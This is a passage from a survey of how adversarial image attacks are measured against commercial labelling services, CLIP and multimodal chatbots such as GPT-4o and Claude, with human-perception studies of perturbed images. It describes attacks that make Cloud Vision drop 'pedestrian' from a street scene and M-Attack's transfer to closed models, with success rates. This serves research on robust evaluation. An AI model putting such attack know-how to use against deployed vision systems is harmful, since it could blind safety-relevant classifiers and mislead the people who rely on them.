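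## Labelling services and vision-language models: labels given as text

An ImageNet classifier has a fixed list of 1,000 labels, and a researcher can look up the score of any of them. Commercial labelling services and vision-language models return words instead, often from an unpublished vocabulary. They might label a military uniform as "uniform", "army" or "a soldier on parade". The researcher has to decide which of these answers match the attacked label, and that decision can change whether an attack counts as successful.

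### Commercial labelling services

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) includes an early test on Clarifai, a company that sold image labelling and kept its models and training data private. The researchers altered pictures using ImageNet classifiers that they could inspect, then sent them to Clarifai. The service used its own vocabulary, so for a photograph labelled "viaduct" in the dataset, it returned words including "bridge", "arch" and "river".

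Because the two vocabularies differed, the researchers judged for themselves whether Clarifai's labels fitted. They accepted the labels for all 100 unaltered photographs. At least one of these judgements was generous, since Clarifai returned "poodle" and "retriever" for an Old English sheepdog.

They then tried 200 targeted attacks, half prepared on a single network (VGG-16) and half on four networks together:

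| Prepared on | Returned labels unrelated to the original | Returned labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

With the four networks, the attack succeeded on 76% of pictures if it only had to remove the original meaning, and on 18% if it also had to put the intended one in its place. People could also disagree about which labels count as "close to the target". For example, a picture of a dog sled, altered with "rosehip" as the target, came back as "cherry", "branch", "fruit", "food" and "season".

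The published word lists can't show how far a label fell, either. They give only five words per picture, starting with those that were rarest across all the results, so the first word is not necessarily the one Clarifai scored highest.

Google Cloud Vision gives scores for only some of its labels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked the service with only this partial list in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). If a label drops off the list, the attacker can't see its score or rank, and so can't tell whether it is just below the cut-off or far below it.

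Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, defined success entirely by the words in the labels returned. Their attack needs only a yes or no after each query, so it works with any condition a program can check. They had noticed that Cloud Vision has many nearly redundant labels. An attack aimed at the exact label "bear" could get stuck when the service returns "grizzly bear", even though that label would serve the attacker just as well.

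In their first test, they tried to make the service label a person as a bear. The top label had to contain "bear", and no returned label could contain "face", "facial expression", "skin" or "person". After 346 queries, the service returned only "bear" (65%), "carnivore" (55%) and "grizzly bear" (53%).

In the second test, they tried to hide the pedestrians in a street scene. The word "pedestrian" had to disappear from the answer, and so did related words such as "person", "walking", "head" and "clothes". The attack met this condition after 1,000 queries:

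| Original picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 91% | Vehicle, 86% |
| Luxury vehicle, 89% | Car, 84% |
| Vehicle, 89% | Fun, 70% |
| Car, 87% | City car, 68% |
| Road, 85% | Luxury vehicle, 68% |
| Snapshot, 84% | Family car, 63% |
| Mode of transport, 81% | Compact car, 61% |

Because the condition covers a group of words, the attack can't succeed by replacing "pedestrian" with "person". The condition also applies to the whole answer, so it would work equally well for a label that started in second or fifth place. In multi-label classification terms, the attack removes a set of related labels together.

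But the result depends heavily on the choice of words. A search for "bear" also matches "beard" and "teddy bear", and a ban on "clothes" doesn't exclude "clothing". A label can also be missing from the answer without having a low score. The lowest score in either test was 53%, so "pedestrian" might still have been close to 50%.

The condition also allows other labels to change. "Road" disappeared along with the pedestrians, and "luxury vehicle" fell from 89% to 68%, although neither was a target. An operator might notice that a street scene has no "road" label. Brunner and colleagues show one picture for each test, so the results establish that such attacks can work but not how often.

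### When the evaluator writes the label list

With CLIP, the model that matches images to captions, the evaluator supplies the labels. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and both produce vectors of length 1. To classify a picture, the evaluator writes a sentence for each candidate label, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the picture with every sentence. As Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, the logit of label $k$ is

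$$z_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\tau}$$

where $v$ is the picture's vector, $t_k$ is the sentence's vector and $\tau$ is a temperature that CLIP learned in training. The product $v \cdot t_k$ measures how similar the two vectors are, with a maximum of 1. A softmax over the list then gives the probabilities.

A label's logit depends only on the picture and that label's own sentence, but its probability and rank also depend on the other labels in the list. Suppose the picture of the soldier has a similarity of 0.300 to "pickelhaube", 0.290 to "military uniform" and 0.275 to "rifle", and the temperature is 0.01. The gaps between the logits are then the same as in the worked example. The table shows what happens when the evaluator edits the list, using invented similarities for the two added labels of 0.295 for "spiked helmet" and 0.292 for "army uniform".

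| Label list | Pickelhaube | Military uniform | Rifle | Added label | Rank of "military uniform" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three labels | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% | – | 2 |
| With "spiked helmet" | 48.6% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 29.5% | 3 |
| With "army uniform" | 52.7% | 19.4% | 4.3% | 23.7% | 3 |
| Without "pickelhaube" | – | 81.8% | 18.2% | – | 1 |

The picture and its similarity to "military uniform" are the same in every row. If an attack counted as successful once the label's probability fell below 20%, simply adding either synonym to the list would count as a success. Comparing an attack's results across different lists therefore requires the similarity or the logit, not just the probability.

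The "army uniform" row is especially misleading. "Military uniform" loses probability and drops a place, but the classifier now gives the two uniform labels a combined 43%, up from 25% when "military uniform" was the only one. An evaluator interested in the meaning could add up the probabilities of all its synonyms, but this favours meanings with many names. If a third uniform label scored as well as "army uniform", the uniform labels would total 54% and overtake "pickelhaube", which would have 43%. Using only the best-scoring wording for each meaning mostly avoids this problem.

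Synonyms can also misdirect an attack. If the list includes "army uniform", a cross-entropy attack on "military uniform" directs 29% of its upward push on the logits at the synonym. Much of that push is probably wasted, because the two sentences have similar vectors and the attack can't easily raise one similarity while lowering the other. Lowering the label's own logit avoids the problem, as in the worked example.

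### Adversarially trained CLIP on pictures with several labels

Lu and colleagues tested whether extra training keeps CLIP's highest-ranked labels correct under attack. Earlier methods mostly train CLIP's image network to move an attacked picture's vector towards that of the sentence for its one correct label. They do little to control how similar the picture is to other labels, even though those similarities can reflect a second object or a related category.

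The new method, *UCAT*, also penalises differences between the full sets of scores for the original and attacked pictures. It first converts each similarity into a positive number,

$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{v \cdot t_k + 1}{\tau'}\right)$$

with $\tau'$ set to 0.07. These numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes both how the evidence divides among the labels and how much evidence there is in total. A softmax keeps only the division. This made a difference in a test on 16 single-label datasets. Matching the softmax probabilities raised average accuracy under a PGD attack from 29.9% to at most 30.1%, while matching the Dirichlet distributions raised it to 32.2%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose much more, from 43.8% to 54.2%.

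Lu and colleagues trained the models on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with one label per picture. They then ran 100-step Carlini-Wagner attacks on pictures from COCO, which have several labels each, against several labels at once. The table gives the *F1 score* of the top three labels, in per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of those three labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the picture's true labels that are among the three. The columns show how much the attack could change each colour value.

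| Model | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without extra training | 45.9 | 25.5 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| FARE | 44.4 | 33.9 | 22.7 | 13.4 |
| TeCoA | 34.1 | 30.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.7 | 33.4 | 28.0 | 18.9 |
| UCAT | 42.1 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 21.6 |

Ordinary CLIP gets an average of 1.36 of its top three labels right on unaltered pictures. The strongest attack reduces this to 0.12. For UCAT, the average falls from 1.25 to 0.64.

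UCAT has the best top-three scores at all three attack strengths, so a user who sees only three labels would be better off with it. At 4/255, however, TeCoA has a higher *mean average precision* (17.6% against 14.6% for UCAT), which measures the ordering of the whole list.

Like the share of labels removed, these averages don't show what happened to any particular label. Synonyms can also distort the scores, because "couch" and "sofa" could take two of the three places if both were on the list.

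### How the answer format changes the result

Multimodal models such as GPT-4o can answer in their own words, choose from a list or pick one of a few options. Kisel and colleagues compared these formats in their 2026 paper, without any attack. They first tested GPT-4o on 625 ImageNet pictures, one from each of 625 categories:

| Labels offered to GPT-4o | Answers that match the dataset label |
|---|---|
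| Four: the dataset label and three at random | 99.6% |
| Four: the dataset label and three with similar names | 95.9% |
| Four: the dataset label and three that EVA-02 tends to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 | 74.7% |

Accuracy drops by 25 points from the first row to the last, although the model and the pictures are the same. A short list of options can also hide the model's top prediction. In the worked example, "military uniform" is second on the full list. If the only options were "military uniform" and three random labels, it would come first with a lead of 8.6 logits. An attack could then lower its logit by 8 without changing the answer.

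The test can't detect an attack on the salient label if that label isn't among the options. When Kisel and colleagues offered GPT-4o only the dataset label and three random ones, its answers matched the corrected labels for almost none of the pictures with wrong dataset labels, because the correct answer wasn't available.

Free answers match the dataset label more often for some models and less often for others. On all 31,250 validation pictures from the 625 categories, GPT-4o matched the label 70.9% of the time with free answers and 75.4% with the full list. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, matched it 62.0% of the time with free answers and 43.4% with the full list.

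Part of the difference comes from answers that aren't on the list. Even when told to choose from it, LLaVA-OneVision gave another answer for 26.8% of pictures and GPT-4o for 5.3%. Earlier studies counted such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text model to match them to the closest listed label, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%.

They also used this conversion for the free answers. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 63.9% to 70.9%, depending on which text model they used and whether they put the label names into sentences. An attack study that converts answers this way could mistake a change of wording for a change of meaning. For example, if an altered picture led a model to write "old helmet" instead of "spiked helmet", the closest ImageNet label might change from "pickelhaube" to "crash helmet".

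A model's answer for one picture can depend on the other pictures in the same request. When Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o groups of pictures from a single category, the model often gave them all the same label, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0%. Its accuracy also varied slightly between repeated runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. An attack study on such a model should therefore send the unaltered pictures more than once, in the same groupings as the altered ones, to measure how often answers change without an attack.

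An open vocabulary can change the salient label, because it depends on which candidates people see. For a photograph with the dataset label "breakwater", GPT-4o answered "seagull", which isn't an ImageNet label. The annotators chose "albatross" and "mountain" from the labels available, but someone free to use any word might well have said "seagull" too.

### Keywords from the target picture

Attacks on multimodal models often use a second picture as the target instead of a label. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attack, *M-Attack*. It alters a source picture so that several CLIP models place it close to a chosen target picture, and relies on the change also working against commercial models. Each colour value can change by up to 16 steps out of 255.

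Li and colleagues measured success with a new metric, the *Keyword Matching Rate*. They wrote several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and asked the commercial model to describe the altered source picture. They then used GPT-4o to check which keywords the description contained. Words with a similar meaning, such as "chew" for "bite", counted as matches. The researchers reviewed a fifth of GPT-4o's output by hand.

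For the second measure, the commercial model described the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the rating was above 0.3. The table gives the share of 100 pictures that met each criterion.

| Model | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords | Judge's rating above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
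| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| o1 | 83% | 67% | 20% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |

The same attack on GPT-4o succeeds 95% or 13% of the time, depending on which of the four criteria is used. None of them measures whether the model still names what was in the original picture, because the keywords and the judge's comparison all come from the target.

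Suppose an attacker alters the picture of the soldier to resemble the child eating cake. These invented descriptions show how the keyword count can differ from what happens to "military uniform":

| Description of the altered picture | Target keywords matched | Uniform still mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| "A child eats a slice of cake" | 3 of 3 | No |
| "A soldier in uniform eats a slice of cake" | 2 of 3 | Yes |
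| "A blurry, abstract pattern" | 0 of 3 | No |
| "A man in a spiked helmet" | 0 of 3 | No |

The second description succeeds by the keyword measure and the last two fail, but an attacker who wants to suppress "military uniform" would score all three the opposite way.

Answers like the third description are common. Li and colleagues examined failed attempts by three older attacks and found that many of the models' descriptions contained words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The share ranged from 6% to 21% for GPT-4o and from 45% to 76% for Gemini 2.0. Some of these failed attempts may still have removed the original label very effectively.

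*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate results for targeted and untargeted attacks. On four open models, M-Attack brought the answer close enough to the target on an average of 14.1% of pictures. In an untargeted test, the average success rate was 42.6%, about three times as high. The untargeted rates are higher where the reported similarity is lower, so they evidently measure how far the answer moved from the original.

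### Who chooses the keywords

The choice of keywords determines which label a test covers. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) uses three hand-written keywords per picture and counts how often one, two or all three match. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which covers newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, uses GPT-4o to extract a few nouns as keywords from a caption of the target picture. A match can be the same noun or a WordNet synonym.

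Automatic extraction saves work and treats every picture in the same way, but it limits the keywords to words in the caption. If a caption describes the soldier as "a man in a spiked helmet", the keywords are "man" and "helmet", and the test would not cover "military uniform", even though most people would choose that label. Extracting only nouns also leaves out actions, so "eating" could not be a keyword for the child with the cake.

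To test an attack on the salient label, people should choose keywords from the original picture before the attack, including synonyms such as "army uniform" and "soldier's clothing". The attack succeeds if the model's output contains at least one keyword for the unaltered picture and none for the altered one. The first condition excludes pictures that would count as successes even without a perturbation.

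A single description is still weak evidence about a label's strength, because a model may recognise the uniform without mentioning it. A direct question, such as "Is anyone in this picture wearing a military uniform?", would test whether the model still recognises the uniform, while a free description tests whether the model mentions it unprompted. An attack could easily change one result without changing the other.

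### Where the judge draws the line

Li and colleagues also ran M-Attack and an older method, AnyAttack, on 1,000 pictures and reported success at several thresholds for the judge's rating:

| Rating must exceed | GPT-4o, M-Attack | GPT-4o, AnyAttack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
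| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack is slightly ahead at a threshold of 0.3 and behind at 0.5. The instructions to the judge describe ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". About a quarter of the pictures count as successes against GPT-4o only because the threshold is low enough to include such ratings.

The judge also seems to use only a few values. The success rates at a threshold of 0.4 are identical to those at 0.5 for both attacks on all three models tested, and the rates at 0.6 are identical to those at 0.7. Moving the threshold slightly past a value that the judge often uses can change the success rate by 20 points or more.

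Published success rates for M-Attack on GPT-4o vary widely. Li and colleagues report 95% on their 100 pictures, the *Feature Optimal Alignment* paper 73% and the *Multi-Paradigm* paper 9.7%. Different pictures and settings may explain some of this, but the threshold alone could explain much of it, since Li and colleagues' own figure falls from 86.8% to 5.6% as the threshold rises.

The judge's instructions are also a problem for a label that isn't the main subject, because the judge must focus on whether both descriptions have the same main subject and ignore fine details. Suppose a model describes the soldier as "a man in a spiked helmet and a military uniform" before an attack and as "a man in a spiked helmet" after it. The judge would probably rate the two descriptions as very similar, although the attack removed the mention of the uniform.

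## Experiments on people: whether the human label survives the perturbation

The earlier cases all assume that people would give an attacked image the same label as the original. If an attack on "military uniform" made the uniform look like a raincoat to people, the classifier would be right to stop reporting "military uniform". Few attack studies test this assumption. Experiments that show attacked images to people suggest that they usually give the same label, with some exceptions, but that a perturbation can change how they see a picture without changing what they call it.

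Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, count an altered image as misclassified if the answer differs from the label people gave the clean image. They needed this definition because they wanted to fool people, and people could never make a mistake if the correct answer were whatever people answered. The definition works only if the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows, an assumption they state openly.

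The salient label doesn't have this fixed reference point. If most people choose a different label for the altered image, the salient label has changed, and their answers are not errors.

### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues could not calculate gradients for a human brain, so they relied on transfer. They prepared perturbations on ten ImageNet classifiers together, each with an extra layer that imitated how the eye blurs things away from the centre of view. The perturbations pushed images of cats towards "dog", spiders towards "snake" and broccoli towards "cabbage", or the reverse. The budget was 32/255, large enough to be visible on the screen.

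The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of noise patterns. They then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, they also saw pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the category and the test, on two classifiers that had not been used to make them. The flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of those classifiers' predictions.

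People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. One altered picture of a spider looked like a snake to four of the six people who saw it, compared with one of the four who saw the original.

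In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "dog" and "cat" for an aeroplane perturbed towards one of them. The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40/255. In all three groups of categories, people chose the attack's target label more than half the time. Damage to the picture can't explain this, because it would not favour one wrong label over the other.

The effect is much weaker without time pressure. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people who could look for as long as they liked. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. So even at 32/255, people gave the original label about 86% of the time. The remaining difference may arise partly because the perturbation covers up useful parts of the picture. The test had only two buttons, so people could not report that an altered cat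 looked like a fox.

### Making a vase look more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues then tried smaller perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, people might see two versions of a vase of flowers, one perturbed so that classifiers labeled it "cat" and the other so that they labeled it "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat.

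Elsayed and Mozer, two of the researchers, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that neither picture looks anything like a cat and that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. If the perturbations had no effect on people, each picture would get half the choices. The table shows three versions of the experiment, each with almost 400 people. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average over all four budgets.

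| Original photograph | First version | Second version | Chose the first as more cat-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | "Cat" score raised | "Cat" score lowered | 53–55% |
| Something else | "Cat" score raised | Same perturbation, mirrored | 55–57% |
| Something else | "Cat" score raised | Another label's score raised | 55–57% |

("Cat" stands for whichever category the question named. Others included "sheep", "bottle" and "clock".)

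In the last version, people's choices between the same two pictures depended on which category the question named, so they were not just choosing the more distorted one. At the smallest budget, 2/255, they chose the picture that matched the question on 52% of trials, while a classifier that the attack had not used did so on 85.3%. People would reach 52% if the perturbation decided their choice on only 4% of trials and they guessed on the rest. The equivalent figure for the classifier is 71%.

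Before the attack, "cat" is not the top label for the vase for either people or the classifier. The attack makes it the classifier's top label, but people still see a vase. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered pictures, the participants made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. A study that recorded only those answers would have found almost no effect. Comparing pairs reveals an effect because both pictures show the same vase, so people can't use the vase to choose between them. This is similar to measuring a label's logit instead of its rank.

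The first row of the table describes the closest human test of a score-lowering attack on a salient label. People still saw a cat in both pictures, but one looked slightly less like a cat. An attack on "military uniform" might weaken people's impression of the uniform in the same way. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from lowering one score and how much from raising the other, and simple blurring or sharpening could also have contributed.

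A classifier's scores only weakly predict how much people's impressions of a given picture change. Across individual images, the correlation between people's choices and those of a separate classifier ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

### Guessing the classifier's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can guess the label a classifier gives to an adversarial image. Most of their experiments used patterns that look meaningless but that a classifier confidently labels as familiar objects. People chose between the classifier's label and a random alternative for 48 such patterns, and they picked the classifier's label 74% of the time.

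Participants also did better than chance when the alternative was the classifier's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants matched the classifier more often than chance. The figure was 90% when the question was simply "What is this?"

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count people, not answers. With 48 labels, random guessing produces an average of one match in 48 pictures. Everyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the classifier, as did half of those with exactly one. If all participants guessed at random, this rule would count 45% of them as agreeing: the 26% expected to get two or more matches, plus half of the 37% expected to get exactly one.

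Average agreement was about 10%, or five pictures in 48, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants matched the classifier on half of the pictures. In the experiment with the second-ranked label, average agreement was 62%, compared with 50% by chance.

Dujmović and colleagues also changed the alternative labels people could choose from. For a pattern with a bright orange curve, which the classifier called "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other choices. Over ten such patterns, people agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People seem to have succeeded mainly by ruling out labels that obviously didn't fit. Zhou and Firestone had tried to prevent this by using the classifier's second choice as the alternative. Dujmović and colleagues reply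 that when a classifier is 99% sure of its first choice, its second choice need not be the hardest alternative for a person.

Even the stronger results don't show that the salient label changed, because someone can correctly guess that a classifier labeled an image "jaguar" and still see a daisy. In a test with altered handwritten digits, people had to say which other digit the classifier chose, so the original digit wasn't an option. In another test, people compared two wrong labels for photographs with a small visible patch in one corner.

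In a preprint of the paper, Zhou and Firestone (2018) point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to *be* a dog, but a classifier has to pick a label either way. They also doubt that people could find the gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon", because the change to each pixel is tiny.

### Small distances that change the label

The experiments so far used perturbations designed to fool classifiers. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a perturbation of the same size could change what people see if it were designed to. They made two altered versions of each picture, one meant to fool only a classifier and the other meant to fool people as well.

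For handwritten digits, a team member made the second version by hand in a photo editor. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack started from or moved towards images with low *structural similarity* to the original, a measure that roughly follows people's judgements of image quality. Each of the 399 participants saw only one version of the pictures and chose among ten labels. The table shows how often they chose the original label.

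| Size of the change | Pictures | Unaltered | Meant to fool the classifier | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 5% of pixels | Digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Total size 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Up to 0.1 per colour value (about 25/255) | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A limit on the size of a perturbation therefore doesn't guarantee that the salient label survives. With a few strokes, a person can turn one digit into another while changing no more pixels than an ordinary attack does. But ordinary attacks aren't designed to make such changes, and they clearly reduced the number of people who gave the original label only in one case, at a perturbation size of 25/255.

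The total sizes in this table can't be compared directly with those for ImageNet, because the pictures differ in size. A CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide, so a total size of 6 equals changing every colour value by about 28/255. On an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide, the same total equals a change of about 4/255. The PGD perturbations in Zhang and Wu's comparison have more than twice that total size, but still come to only about 9/255 per value.

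A result at 8/255, a standard perturbation budget, is more worrying for benchmarks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that combines several resolutions of each picture. After one attack, both the classifier and human observers overwhelmingly labelled a picture of a house as "road". After another, people consistently saw a picture of the sea as a mountain. The paper reports that successful attacks "not infrequently" affected people in similar ways.

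A benchmark would count the house as a classifier error, although the classifier agreed with the people who saw the same picture. This may become more common as classifiers improve. If a classifier relies on the same features as people, an attacker has to change those features to fool it.

### When people lose the label and the classifier keeps it

Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, proposed studying the opposite failure, in which an image changes for people but not for the classifier. If $g$ is the label a person gives and $f$ the classifier's, the altered image $x'$ has to satisfy

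$$g(x') \neq g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = g(x)$$

An attack can't consult a person at every step, so Borji replaced the first condition with a *minimum* perturbation size. The attack raises the probability of the correct label while making the perturbation large enough to ruin the image. The 2022 paper assumed that people would fail to classify the resulting images correctly, but did not test this.

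Borji (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, includes a pilot in which five people labeled CIFAR-10 pictures with one of the dataset's labels or "cannot tell". The classifier kept the correct label on every picture.

| Total size of the change | People correct, attack | People correct, random noise of the same size | "Cannot tell", attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 6% |
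| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

Each perturbation size above zero had only 12 to 23 judgements for the attack, so small differences mean little, but people's recognition clearly fell overall. Random noise reduced it about as much. Unlike the noise, the attack leaves the classifier highly confident in its answer.

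By the usual measures, the classifier is perfectly robust on these pictures. But at a perturbation size of 16, most people can't name anything in them, so the classifier has no salient label to match. That size is far outside the usual budget, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a total size of about 1.7. People in the pilot did as well at sizes 1 and 2.5 as on unaltered pictures.

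### How long the original label can stand

For an ordinary photograph with one clear object, it is reasonable to assume that the salient label stays correct under perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255. It probably stays correct for most such photographs at 16/255 too. At 32/255 it is still correct most of the time, but not often enough to assume it. Some attack studies, including the one by Ozbulak and colleagues, use even larger budgets.

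Whether people *notice* a perturbation is a separate question from whether they still give the picture its original label. A person may notice the noise and still name the soldier's uniform, or see nothing unusual in a picture of a house that now looks like a road. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which tested a successor to M-Attack, participants identified 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

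*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks that have no fixed pixel budget, collected more than 30,000 ratings from people. It found early signs that a high success rate against classifiers doesn't mean an attack's perturbations are hard to see.

The evidence is weakest for pictures with several competing labels, which matter most here, because these experiments mostly used pictures with one intended category or gave people only two choices. Suppose 55% of people would choose "military uniform" for the soldier and 45% "pickelhaube". A majority vote of nine people then gives "military uniform" 62% of the time. If an attack reduces the "military uniform" share to 50%, the vote is equally likely to go either way. With the same five-point drop from 90% to 85%, the vote would still give "military uniform" more than 99% of the time.

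Researchers should therefore collect the salient label again when the original vote was close, the budget is above 16/255, or the attack has no pixel limit. They should do the same for small images and for classifiers trained to be robust, even at 8/255. Relabeling a sample of the successful attacks may be enough to show whether the salient label often changes.

The new annotators should not have seen the original pictures, because they might remember them. They need the same candidate labels as before and a "cannot tell" option. A separate group should relabel the unaltered pictures at the same time. With the 55% share above, the majority labels of two groups of nine would differ 47% of the time for the *unaltered* soldier. Without this control, researchers would attribute those changes to the attack.

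If most people see a raincoat in the perturbed image, the classifier's lower score for "military uniform" is no longer evidence of a weakness. Researchers should count such images separately from those in which people still see the uniform.
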